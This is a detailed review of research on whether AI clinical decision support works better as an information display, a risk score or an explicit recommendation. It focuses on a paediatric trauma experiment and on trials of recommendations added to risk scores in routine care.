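# AI information displays versus explicit AI recommendations for clinicians: effects on diagnostic accuracy, speed and trust

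## What counts as an information display and what counts as a recommendation

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician information, risk estimates or advice about a particular patient. Early systems mostly applied rules written from the medical literature and local practice. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to find patterns in large amounts of patient data. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the output harder for a clinician to check, because it no longer comes directly from a rule with published evidence behind it.

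An information display gathers, orders or highlights facts about the patient without naming a diagnosis or an action. A recommendation names a diagnosis to accept or an action to take. A risk score falls between the two, giving a probability or risk category for a condition, an event or a need for treatment without specifying a response. Although the clinician always makes the final decision, the three differ in how much of the reasoning the software has already done.

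### One injured child, five levels of support

In this invented example, a car has hit a seven-year-old girl, and the trauma team has minutes to decide whether she needs a blood transfusion. In the ambulance, her heart rate was 128 and her systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a blood pressure reading) was 98. On arrival, her heart rate is 146 and her systolic pressure is 82. She is pale, her belly is tender, and a cut on her scalp looks worse than it is.

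Without AI, the team leader stands at the foot of the bed and hears all this as people call it out. The leader has to remember the ambulance figures, know what is normal for a seven-year-old, notice the trend, connect it with the belly and decide what to do.

An information display collects the same facts on a screen as they come in. The heart rate and blood pressure appear in red, arrows show that both are getting worse, and the tender belly is listed first among the findings. Mastrianni and colleagues designed displays of roughly this kind for injured children, with abnormal values highlighted and colours showing changes in vital signs. The leader no longer has to remember the numbers or compare them with a norm, but still has to work out what the facts mean together (internal bleeding is the obvious worry), how likely that is and what to do about it.

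A risk score combines the findings and adds a line such as "probability of needing a transfusion: 70%". The leader must still judge whether the figure fits this girl and decide how high the probability has to be before she gets blood. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, note that a prediction needs a threshold if it is to influence decisions, and they describe the threshold as a cut-off that balances likely benefit against likely harm. Let p be the probability that she needs blood, B the benefit of giving it if she does, and H the harm of giving it if she does not. Transfusing makes sense when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, which means when p is above H ÷ (B + H). The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal.

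A recommendation gives the clinician an instruction, such as "transfuse", based on a threshold already set in the software or in the data behind it. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that a system of this kind presupposes the aim of the decision, the acceptable means and a particular way of weighing costs and side effects. The clinician can then only accept or reject the advice, and a bare instruction gives little basis for rejecting it.

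The last level is a recommendation with an explanation of why the AI produced it. A feature-based explanation lists the facts that weighed most, here falling blood pressure and a tender belly. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the output, for example that the software would not have recommended blood if the pressure had stayed at 98. The leader can compare these reasons with the child's condition, but someone has to make that comparison in the time available. They also have to consider whether a fact the software never received, such as a bleeding disorder the mother has just mentioned, changes the answer.

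### The four stages of automation, and the names in different fields

These levels can be sorted using a general scheme for automation proposed by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which has four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Collecting the girl's vital signs on one screen is acquisition. Marking them as abnormal, showing the trend and computing a risk score are all analysis, although the score goes much further than the red numbers. "Transfuse" is selection, with or without an explanation. None of the five levels carries out the action, as a pump that started the blood by itself would.

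Whether an AI's diagnosis counts as information or a recommendation depends on which decision the clinician is making. A diagnosis is a product of analysis, and it leaves the treatment open. In Zeiser's example, software classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, and the doctor may still remove it, watch it or leave it alone. The output is therefore information for a doctor choosing the treatment. But it is a recommendation for a specialist whose only task is to say whether the mole is cancerous, because the specialist can accept it as the whole answer.

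Several fields draw a similar distinction under different names. Aviation researchers distinguish status displays, which show a pilot that ice is forming on the aircraft, from command displays, which show what to do about it. In medicine, Reilly and Evans (2006), in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*, separated prediction rules from decision rules. As Cowley and colleagues describe the distinction, assistive rules give only a probability, while directive rules also suggest a test or treatment. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared descriptive with prescriptive advice on calls to a fictitious mental-health crisis line. The prescriptive wording was "our model thinks you should call for police help"; the descriptive wording was a notice that the model had flagged the call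 for risk of violence. The flag appeared in exactly the cases where the prescriptive advice was to call the police, so only the wording differed.

These pairs look interchangeable, but a risk score does not land on the same side in all of them.

| Source of the names | Output that stops short of advice | Output that advises | Where a risk score falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Status display | Command display | Closest to status |
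| Reilly and Evans | Assistive prediction rule | Directive decision rule | Assistive |
| Adam and colleagues | Descriptive flag | Prescriptive recommendation | Close to descriptive, unless someone has tied scores to actions |
| Zeiser | Descriptive system | Prescriptive system | Descriptive |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Information synthesis | Information and recommendations | Shown together with the recommendation |

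A study that compared "descriptive" with "prescriptive" AI therefore may not have tested an information display. It may have compared a risk flag with an instruction. Product names are no more reliable. Cowley and colleagues found that authors used "clinical decision rule", "risk score", "prognostic model" and about ten other terms interchangeably, whether or not the tool recommended anything. The only reliable way to tell a display from a recommendation is to check what appears on the screen.

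### Where the boundary blurs

What appears on the screen does not always show whether a system is displaying information or making a recommendation. Highlighting directs attention. If the display had shown the girl's scalp wound in red and her belly in grey, it would have pushed the team towards the wrong diagnosis without naming one. A surgical resident who tried the displays of Mastrianni and colleagues worried that a synthesis might put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". One of the layouts they explored split the findings into those for an intervention and those against it. That layout makes no recommendation, but it frames the decision as whether to carry out that intervention. Zeiser argues more broadly that descriptive output always involves value judgements, since people decide what the software should detect, which data it learns from and how it represents them.

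Risk scores display information, but a score can work as a recommendation for one patient and not for another. A score of 90% is above any threshold that most clinicians would consider for a transfusion, so it amounts to advice. A score of 30% is above some reasonable thresholds and below others, so the clinician still has to choose. Some clinicians dislike having to do so. One emergency physician, shown "medium risk", told Mastrianni and colleagues, "I'll be like, is it recommended, or is it not?" The effect also depends on the reader. In Zeiser's account, a person who takes an output as a recommendation leaves the overall verdict to the system, whatever the designers intended.

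The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices and exempts the rest. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) exempts software that provides "information and options", including a ranked list of treatments, provided it meets the other legal conditions. Software that gives a "specific" diagnostic or treatment output, or a directive, is not exempt, although the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. Its first example of software that gives a single appropriate recommendation is a prediction of future cardiovascular risk, which in the terms above is a plain risk score. The same prediction for the next 24 hours counts as a device that the agency will oversee. The exempt functions also include a flag for low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, although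 that flag reads as a suggestion to reconsider the prescription.

The FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, since the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that recommended a transfusion for the injured girl would therefore not be exempt, no matter how well it explained the recommendation.

### Accuracy, reliance and the odds ratio

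Experiments on these formats usually use vignettes, which are written, spoken or filmed patient cases. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of decisions that match the study's reference answer. These decisions may concern treatment rather than diagnosis, as in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues. In other studies, the reference answer may be a laboratory result, a panel's opinion or what later happened to the patient.

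Over-reliance means following AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both describe behaviour, whereas trust is what people report about the AI, so a clinician can report little trust and still follow the output most of the time. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on suggestions from an automated system. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the user follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. An information display gives no advice to follow, but it can still contribute to an error of omission if it fails to highlight an important finding.

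Many studies report their results as odds ratios. Suppose clinicians working alone get 60 decisions right and 40 wrong, so their odds of being right are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. With AI they get 75 right and 25 wrong, so their odds are 3. The odds ratio is 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The odds doubled, but accuracy rose only from 60% to 75%. For clinicians who start at 90%, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to about 95%. Papers normally give the ratio with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the range includes 1, the data do not rule out that the AI made no difference.

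### What each format might be expected to do

One argument for recommendations is that they take less attention to use. A team leader in a noisy room has little to spare, and "transfuse" is easier to take in than six coloured numbers. A recommendation can also correct a mistake. People under time pressure tend to look for evidence that supports their first idea, so a leader who has already blamed a scalp wound for the patient's condition can read a neutral list of findings as support for that view. A recommendation that contradicts the leader's plan is harder to misread in this way.

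Supporters of information displays worry that recommendations also influence clinicians when they are wrong. A clinician who receives an answer may stop looking for one, and the AI's error may then harm the patient. Supporters also argue that organised facts suit clinicians, who work by forming a hypothesis and testing it against the findings, and that a display leaves clinicians with more say over the decision. Physicians told Mastrianni and colleagues that they feared the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation preserved in the patient's record.

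In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the clinician alone would be wrong and the AI right in 24, the clinician would be right and the AI wrong in 10, and the two would agree in the other 66. A clinician who switched to the AI's answer in half of each type of disagreement would gain 12 correct decisions and lose 5. One who could tell good advice from bad would do better, and one who deferred only when the AI's answer sounded certain might do worse. An information display offers no answer to switch to, so any gain must come from the clinician reasoning better with the same facts, including in cases where the clinician had already decided.

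## The direct test: trauma clinicians with no AI, with information, and with a recommendation added

Mastrianni and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which the same clinicians worked without AI, with an information display, and with that display plus a recommendation. The clinicians made two treatment decisions: whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion, and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure for a brain injury. They got more decisions right with the recommendation than without AI. But most of them had settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared, so it is unclear how much of the gain the recommendation caused.

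### How the researchers designed the displays

The researchers first emailed a survey to 79 surgeons and emergency physicians at Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C., asking what they would want from an AI system when deciding whether to give blood. The 19 who replied had an average of 14 years' experience, and all but two were emergency physicians. Seventeen wanted the system to recommend interventions. Fifteen wanted the probability that the patient would receive a transfusion, and 15 wanted the patient information behind the output. Only three cared how the developers had built the model, and only three cared how well it performed. But some clinicians in the later experiment gave the lack of information about the AI's training as a reason not to trust it.

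Nine emergency physicians then gave half-hour interviews. They described how they judge blood loss and brain injury, sketched a display, and commented on mock-ups with and without recommendations. Most were open to the idea, and one thought AI could "combine these many data points faster than I would as a human". The researchers drew three design rules from the interviews: highlight abnormal values, show trends for values that change, and keep the screen uncluttered.

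The physicians wanted clear advice and the freedom to overrule it. One liked seeing facts about the patient beside a recommendation because they offered a "peek under the hood of the model". Another welcomed an AI that would "make me pause", as long as clinicians' own judgement still counted.

The finished information display also showed the number and severity of abnormal findings. It left out injured parts of the body that had no bearing on the two decisions, so the designers had already filtered some of the information. The second display showed the same information plus a risk score and a recommendation for each of the two treatments.

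### Twelve cases against the clock

The researchers wanted cases hard enough for support to matter. They used two existing statistical models, one that estimates an injured child's probability of receiving a transfusion and one that estimates the probability of a neurosurgical intervention. In five years of the hospital's records, they found 28 "borderline" patients whose risk was in or near the middle range according to at least one model.

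The experiment also needed a reference answer for each decision. Whether a patient received blood is a poor guide to whether they needed it, because hospitals often transfuse patients unnecessarily and some patients bleed to death before blood reaches them. A surgeon and an emergency physician therefore reviewed each chart independently and judged whether the child had needed blood. The researchers excluded four children because the two reviewers disagreed about them. For neurosurgery, the reference answer was whether the child had received an intervention, which is a weaker standard because the original surgeons could have been wrong.

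The experiment used 12 of the remaining 24 cases. Six were borderline for transfusion and six for neurosurgery, and half of the children in each group had needed the treatment.

Each case was a video in which a voice read out the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, much as a trauma team leader would hear them. The recordings lasted 91 seconds on average. A monitor showed the child's vital signs in every condition, including the one without AI. Clinicians had the length of the recording plus 30 seconds, shown on a countdown clock, to say which of five interventions the child needed. The researchers analysed only the answers on blood and neurosurgery, and included the other three interventions for realism.

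In the two AI conditions, findings appeared on the display as the voice reported them. The risk scores and recommendations appeared only when the recording ended. Until then, the two AI displays worked the same way.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations by taking the reference answers and deliberately reversing some. The risk scores came from the two statistical models. Each clinician saw three cases without AI, three with the information display and six with recommendations. Those six cases included 12 recommendations, of which nine (75%) were right. The three wrong ones all concerned borderline decisions, where a mistake would look natural. Clinicians knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, a news release about the study, gives the error rate as one decision in eight. That figure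 divides the same three errors by all 24 decisions that each clinician made, including the 12 without a recommendation.

Thirty-five clinicians from six US hospital systems took part. Twenty worked in surgery, 16 of them residents (doctors still training in their specialty). Ten worked in emergency medicine and five in critical care. The researchers excluded the decisions of one critical care physician who had trouble playing two of the videos. The remaining 34 clinicians made two decisions in each of 12 cases, for a total of 816.

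### Accuracy in the three conditions

The percentages below come from Drexel University, and the odds ratios from Mastrianni and colleagues.

| Condition | Decisions | Correct | Adjusted odds ratio against no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 204 | 55.8% | 1 (the baseline) |
| Information display | 204 | 56.3% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information display, risk score and recommendation | 408 | 64.4% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

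Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no decisions right, so the 55.8% accuracy without AI shows how hard the cases were. Clinicians got about 115 of 204 decisions right with the information display, compared with 114 of 204 without AI. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher with the recommendation added than in either of those conditions, but still below the 75% a clinician would have scored by following every recommendation.

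The odds ratios are adjusted for the clinician's specialty and training, the order of the conditions, the treatment in question, whether the decision was borderline, and other differences between the cases. Only the comparison between the recommendation condition and no AI was statistically significant. The same was true among the 510 borderline decisions, where its odds ratio was 2.23, with an interval from 1.29 to 3.87.

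The difficulty of the decision affected accuracy far more than the format did. The odds of a correct answer were 5.76 times as high when the decision was not borderline, and 1.74 times as high for neurosurgery decisions as for transfusion decisions. They were 2.22 times as high for critical care physicians as for emergency physicians, but only four critical care physicians remained in the analysis.

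The adjusted odds ratios are larger than the percentages imply. A rise from 55.8% to 64.4% gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.43, but the adjusted figure is 1.80. A rise from 55.8% to 56.3% gives 1.02, but the adjusted figure is 1.26. The likely explanation is that the cases clinicians saw without AI were somewhat easier, and the model corrected for that. Adjusting for a strong predictor tends to push an odds ratio away from 1, but that effect alone would hardly change one that starts at 1.02. Specialty, training and type of treatment cannot explain the difference either, because every clinician worked in all three conditions and answered both questions in every case. The adjustment made little difference to the comparison between the two AI formats, where the odds ratio was 1.40 before adjustment and 1.44 after it.

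### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

These results do not establish that adding a recommendation is better than showing information alone, even if they suggest that recommendations help and information does not. In the direct comparison between the two AI formats, the odds ratio was 1.44 in favour of adding the recommendation, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14, p = 0.15).

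The data also don't show that the two formats work equally well. Clinicians were correct 56.3% of the time with the information display. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 0.96 would mean about 55% correct with a recommendation, and one of 2.14 would mean about 73%. The data are therefore compatible both with no effect from the recommendation and with a gain of 17 percentage points.

The result for the information display is just as imprecise. The interval for its odds ratio against no AI runs from 0.79 to 1.98, which corresponds to roughly 50% to 71% correct. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the experiment was too small to rule out no benefit or slight harm.

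Mastrianni and colleagues tested two hypotheses, that each AI display would improve on no AI, and the results supported only the one about recommendations. They did not set out to rank the two formats. Showing that two formats are equally good requires deciding beforehand how small a difference must be to count as negligible, and using a sample large enough for the whole confidence interval to fit within that margin.

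### Time, preferences and comments

The format had no detectable effect on how long clinicians took to give their first answer (p = 0.87) or their final one (p = 0.34). Drexel University reasonably presents this as a sign that the technology did not slow decisions down. But the experiment had little chance of showing that a recommendation speeds decisions up, because everyone heard the recording at the same pace and the recommendation came at the end, when most clinicians had already answered.

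In about half of all decisions, clinicians first answered after the ambulance report and the first vital signs in hospital but before any examination findings. They had answered in 44 of the 408 transfusion decisions by the time the voice had described how the injury happened. They later changed their answers in 89 of the 816 decisions (11%), more often about neurosurgery than about transfusion, and ran out of time in only eight.

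After the 12 cases, the clinicians ranked the three conditions. They ranked both AI displays as more effective than no AI, although the result for the information display was borderline (p = 0.05). They also preferred the recommendation to no AI (p = 0.049). The two AI displays did not differ significantly in any ranking. The effectiveness rankings only loosely matched the clinicians' accuracy, which was almost the same with the information display as with no AI.

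The clinicians' comments on the recommendations were sharply divided. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, often adding that they had already made up their minds when the advice arrived. Several of these eighteen found it useful to get advice that conflicted with their own view. One emergency physician said such advice had value even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". Another had changed some answers without always being sure that the changes were right.

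Twelve clinicians ignored the recommendations. Some thought the recommendations lacked nuance. Others distrusted a system that could be wrong and had been trained in ways no one had explained to them. One senior surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data", and said that knowing how colleagues had trained was a reason to trust them that did not apply to the AI. The surgeon also found it "discomfiting" when a recommendation conflicted with their own decision.

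Rank also affected how clinicians felt about contradicting the AI. One surgical resident felt they had been "learning from the AI" and expected to be more afraid of contradicting it with a real patient. Another resident thought overruling it would be hard but possible, because doctors already disagree with test results. Several clinicians worried that other members of the trauma team might distrust them if they didn't follow a recommendation.

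Clinicians were less uneasy about the information display. They used it to review findings that are hard to keep track of when people call them out, to spot abnormal values, and to check their logic as the case unfolded. One called it "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues see a risk in that attitude, because a display can also mislead and clinicians may examine it less critically than a recommendation. Their display did not show which important findings were still missing, and they suggest that showing this might have helped clinicians decide whether to wait.

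### Did the recommendation cause the gain?

In 134 of the 408 decisions in the recommendation condition, the clinician answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared, so it could not have affected the decision. The 64.4% still includes those 134 decisions.

In the recommendation condition, clinicians were also more accurate when the recommendation did not appear and so could not have influenced them. When it did appear, they finished with the right answer in 168 of 274 decisions (61%). The overall figure of 64.4% implies that they were right in about 95 of the other 134 (71%). Seeing the recommendation does not necessarily explain the lower accuracy, because people probably move on quickly when a case seems clear.

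The timing of the final answers supports the same conclusion. Mastrianni and colleagues separated the answers clinicians settled on during the recording from those they settled on afterward.

| Condition | Correct, when settled during the recording | Correct, when settled after the recording |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information display | 55% | 65% |
| Information display, risk score and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

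The nine-point gap between 55% and 64% arose while clinicians in both AI conditions saw the same kind of display. After the recording, when only one group had a recommendation, the gap was three points. Clinicians in the recommendation condition gave about four-fifths of their final answers before the recommendation appeared.

#### Counting the changed answers

If the recommendations worked by correcting mistakes, clinicians should have changed wrong answers to right ones after seeing them. The published counts allow a nearly complete check. Clinicians gave 69 wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation. The written breakdown lists 51 that clinicians had already chosen and kept, and 15 that it describes as switches to a wrong answer, which leaves three unaccounted for.

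Unlike the other breakdowns in the same passage, this one does not include clinicians who gave their first answer only after the recommendation appeared. The missing group is therefore probably clinicians who first answered at that point and were wrong. Either 15 clinicians switched and three answered late, or three switched and 15 answered late.

| What the clinician did | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
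|---|---|---|
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Kept a right answer | 88 | 29 |
| Kept a wrong answer | 51 | 26 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 3 or 15 | 2 |
| First answered afterwards, and was right | 29 | 6 |
| First answered afterwards, and was wrong | 15 or 3 | 6 |
| Never answered | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

Three switches is much more believable than 15, which would mean that 15 times a clinician gave up a right answer just after the AI had agreed with it. If the figure is three, clinicians changed 16 answers for the better and five for the worse after a recommendation appeared, a net gain of 11. If it is 15, they changed 17 for the worse, a net loss of one.

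The recommendation condition's advantage was much larger than that. Its accuracy was 64.4% rather than 56.3% on 408 decisions, or about 33 extra correct answers, and on the more favourable reading changed answers account for a third of those. First answers given after the recommendation appeared explain little of the rest. On the same reading, 35 of these 56 answers (63%) were correct, no better than the 65% that clinicians with information alone achieved after the recording.

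Just before the recommendation appeared, about 62% of clinicians' answers were correct, already well above the accuracy in the other two conditions. This figure is calculated by changing each revised answer back to what it had been.

#### The missing effect of wrong advice

If clinicians relied on the recommendations, they should also have done better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues tested for this among the 408 decisions and found no detectable effect of whether the recommendation was correct (p = 0.47).

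The raw figures look less clear-cut. Clinicians gave the right final answer 65% of the time after a correct recommendation and 51% of the time after an incorrect one. But the incorrect recommendations all concerned borderline decisions, which were harder anyway. Some of the difference was there before any advice appeared, when clinicians were right on about 58% of the decisions that would get a correct recommendation and 53% of those that would get an incorrect one. The test was also weak, because clinicians saw an incorrect recommendation in only 71 decisions. They may have relied on the recommendations, but too little for the test to detect.

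Even if something on the screen did help at the end, it may not have been the recommendation. Each recommendation appeared with a risk score, and the experiment had no condition that showed the score alone. A clinician who saw a high probability of transfusion might have changed their answer without the recommendation, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

#### What else could explain the early lead

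The cases shown with recommendations may have been easier, which would explain why clinicians were ahead in that condition from the beginning. The researchers varied the order in which clinicians met the three conditions, which evens out practice and fatigue, but they do not say whether each case appeared equally often in each condition. The shift between the raw and adjusted odds ratios suggests that it did not. The statistical model allowed for differences between cases and left the odds ratio between the two AI formats almost unchanged, which counts against this explanation. But with only 12 cases, the model could not estimate the difficulty of each one precisely.

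Chance could also explain the nine-point gap between the two AI conditions during the recording. With groups of this size, a gap that large would appear about one time in 20 even if the conditions did not differ and every answer were independent. Many answers concerned the same few children, so they were not independent, which makes accidental gaps more common. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gain over no AI, where the p-value was 0.01.

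Expecting a recommendation might also have changed how clinicians listened. After the first case with a recommendation, they could guess that more would come, and some may have listened more carefully to have their own view ready. The experiment did not measure this. The number of clinicians who moved on without waiting suggests that many gave the advice little thought.

Mastrianni and colleagues favour a different explanation. They think the recommendations often made clinicians recheck decisions they had made early, on little information, while the information display may not have prompted them to question a first impression in the same way. The comments and some of the counts support this view. Clinicians changed a wrong answer in 15 of 66 decisions (23%) when a correct recommendation contradicted it, but changed a right answer in only two of 31 (6%) when an incorrect recommendation contradicted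 it. This would be expected if clinicians reconsidered the case when challenged rather than simply giving way, although two changes in 31 decisions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Clinicians who recheck a decision often keep it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, an earlier study of AI treatment recommendations, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to think aloud as they decided. Advice that conflicted with a clinician's first assessment sometimes made them less confident without changing what they did. Seven of the participants made 21 decisions with the AI, and their transcripts gave no sign that it had influenced any of those decisions. The trauma clinicians similarly kept 51 of the 66 wrong answers that a correct recommendation had contradicted.

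Rechecking therefore probably improved some decisions, perhaps a dozen of the 408, but it cannot explain why clinicians were ahead before they had anything to recheck. Most of the eight-point gain must have come from something else, most likely uneven cases and chance.

### How far the results carry

The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the clinicians alone. A real system might not outperform clinicians, because the researchers chose cases that were hard to decide using their own statistical models, then took the correct recommendations from the reference answers rather than from those models. A real system built on the same models would have had much less information on which to base its recommendations.

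Clinicians also worked alone at a computer rather than in a trauma room, with no colleagues to consult and no patient to examine. All six hospital systems ran level 1 trauma centres, which provide the highest level of trauma care in the United States, so the results may not carry over to small rural hospitals, where staff see fewer badly injured children. Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge these limits and the small sample, and present the online experiment as a first step before more expensive in-person simulations.

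The researchers also tested only one kind of information display, which did not prompt clinicians to question an answer they had already chosen. They leave open whether a display that prompted clinicians to test their first hypothesis could have the same effect as a recommendation.

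## Adding a recommendation to a risk score in routine care

The trauma clinicians who decided more accurately with a recommendation also saw a risk score at the same time, so that experiment could not separate the effects of the two. Researchers have come closer to separating them in working hospitals and clinics, where they could also track patient outcomes. These studies mainly examine treatment decisions, usually whether to prescribe a drug, and most of the software used written rules or simple statistical models.

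### Why medical informatics came to favour recommendations

Early work in medical informatics used recommendations to remind doctors of things they might forget. At Wishard Memorial Hospital in Indianapolis in the 1970s, a computer checked the records of the next day's patients each evening and printed reminders, which staff attached to the front of the charts. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) dates the first published trial of that system to 1976. When a doctor knows a guideline but has overlooked it, a short instruction is the obvious remedy, while another table of results would add to the doctor's reading.

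In *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005) reviewed 70 randomised studies covering about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. They counted a system as successful if it improved clinical practice by a statistically and clinically significant amount, and 68% of trials met that standard. They then checked each system for 15 features that earlier writers had thought important, and used logistic regression to estimate each feature's contribution while holding the others constant.

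Four features predicted success: providing support automatically as part of the clinician's work (p < 0.00001), giving a recommendation and not just an assessment (p = 0.019), providing the support at the time and place of the decision (p = 0.026), and using a computer to generate it (p = 0.029). Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 succeeded. Roshanov and colleagues' counts for the same dataset imply that 18 of the other 39 comparisons succeeded.

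Kawamoto and colleagues found that decision support systems that gave a recommendation had a success rate 35 percentage points higher than systems that gave only an assessment (95% confidence interval 8 to 58). In their example, the assessment is a notice that the patient is at high risk of coronary artery disease, and the recommendation adds an instruction to start a beta blocker, a heart drug. Because that assessment is a risk category, the finding is more relevant to adding advice to a risk score than to adding it to a display of facts. The researchers thought recommendations and the three other features they identified worked by saving clinicians effort.

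### What comparing features across trials can show

No study in this analysis tested the same system with and without its recommendation. The 35-point gap comes from comparing different systems, tested in different places on different problems. Systems that gave recommendations may have succeeded because they dealt with simpler decisions, such as whether a vaccination was due. Regression can adjust only for differences that were recorded. This kind of comparison can identify features worth testing, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how much its own system would gain from adding one.

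The dataset was also small for an analysis of 15 features. It contained 23 unsuccessful comparisons, fewer than two per feature, and Roshanov and colleagues argue that so few failures make false findings and inflated estimates likely. Their rule of ten failures per feature would have required 460 studies. *The perils of meta-regression to identify clinical decision support system success factors* (2015), which Kawamoto later co-wrote, warns that correlating features with outcomes across trials can produce misleading conclusions.

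Counting successes also doesn't show how large the effects were, because a trivial effect can reach statistical significance in a huge trial while a large effect can miss it in a small one. Success often means only that clinicians did more of what the designers wanted. In an earlier series of reviews by Roshanov's group, decision support improved the process of care in 52% to 64% of studies, but improved patients' health in only 15% to 31% of the studies that measured it.

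Roshanov and colleagues ran their own regression on 162 trials, of which 58% showed a benefit. It neither confirmed nor refuted the finding about recommendations, because their six main factors did not include the contrast between a recommendation and an assessment, and they excluded systems that only summarised patient information without giving advice. They did test two of the other features on Kawamoto's list, automatic provision and advice at the time of care, and neither predicted success. The strongest predictor was a requirement that clinicians give a reason for overriding the advice (odds ratio 11.23, 95% confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72).

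### Trials that changed only the recommendation

Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, collected 66 trials that compared decision support with and without a given feature. Very few of them tested the effect of adding a recommendation. Adding one lowered clinicians' adherence to recommended practice by 0.4 percentage points in one trial and raised it by 1.0 point in another. One trial measured patient outcomes and found a difference of −0.7 points. The reviewers concluded, from evidence of low to moderate certainty, that recommendations made little or no difference. They also report that an earlier review by Lobach and colleagues found recommendations more effective, but one by Arditi and colleagues did not. By contrast, providing decision support automatically raised adherence by a median of 22 points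 in three trials.

The one-point gain probably comes from *Point-of-Service Reminders for Prescribing Cardiovascular Medications* (2005), whose result it matches. The trial took place at Southern California Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan that already faxed doctors a one-page summary before appointments with chronically ill patients. The page listed diagnoses, recent prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital visits. Doctors received it for all eligible patients, and for a random half the researchers added a line such as "high CVD risk: start lisinopril" (CVD is cardiovascular disease, and lisinopril is a blood pressure drug).

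That comparison comes close to directly testing an information display against the same display with a recommendation. However, the extra line also contained a risk category, and both versions included unrelated advice, such as reminders about overdue tests. Among 8,557 patients, pharmacies dispensed a recommended type of drug within two weeks of 7.6% of visits with the line and 6.6% of visits without it (adjusted odds ratio 1.19, interval 1.01 to 1.40).

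The effect was small partly because doctors received many of the recommendations at unsuitable visits. The researchers reviewed 50 charts in which a doctor had not followed the advice about the blood pressure drug, and judged 33 of those decisions not inappropriate. Some of the patients had come for an endoscopy or a pacemaker check. The study design may also have understated the benefit, because the same doctors saw patients from both groups. A doctor prompted by one patient's sheet could remember the drug when the next patient's sheet left it out. Still, a gain of one point is not negligible compared with the usual effect of decision support. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites a 2020 review of 122 studies that found an average gain of 5.8% in patients receiving the desired care.

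### One nausea model, with and without advice

Anaesthetists at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands tested the same risk model twice, first without recommendations and then with them. The model predicts whether a patient will feel sick or vomit in the 24 hours after surgery. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, give its formula. It adds up a score:

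L = 0.12 − 0.017 × age + 0.36 if female − 0.50 if a smoker + 0.60 if the patient has had motion sickness or nausea after surgery before + 0.48 for abdominal or middle-ear surgery + 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic − 1.16 for outpatient surgery

The predicted risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L). A 40-year-old woman who does not smoke, was sick after an earlier operation, and is staying in hospital for abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic has an L of 1.23 and a risk of 77%. A 60-year-old man who smokes, has no such history and is having a minor outpatient operation under the same anaesthetic has a risk of 10%. The model is only moderately good at distinguishing patients who become sick from those who do not. Given one of each, it assigns the higher risk to the one who became sick 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

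#### The randomised trial of risk scores alone

In *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription*, Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014) randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients between March 2006 and December 2007. They randomised doctors rather than patients so that no doctor would learn from the scores and apply the lesson to patients in the comparison group. After excluding anaesthetists with fewer than 50 patients, they analysed 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients.

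One group of anaesthetists saw each patient's predicted risk on the screen throughout the operation, with no advice about which drugs to give. The researchers also taught this group how the model worked and how effective the drugs were, and after a year emailed each anaesthetist figures on their own patients. The comparison group worked as usual. The trial therefore tested a risk score combined with a fair amount of education.

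Anaesthetists who saw the risk scores gave preventive treatment at twice the rate of their colleagues (rate ratio 2.0, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4) and matched the amount more closely to the patient's risk. But the patients hardly benefited. In the group with risk scores, 41% felt sick or vomited, compared with 43% under usual care (odds ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10). Given the 43% rate under usual care, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 40% to 45% with risk scores. Unlike the trauma experiment, this trial was large enough for its null result to be informative, because it excludes the ten-point reduction it was designed to detect.

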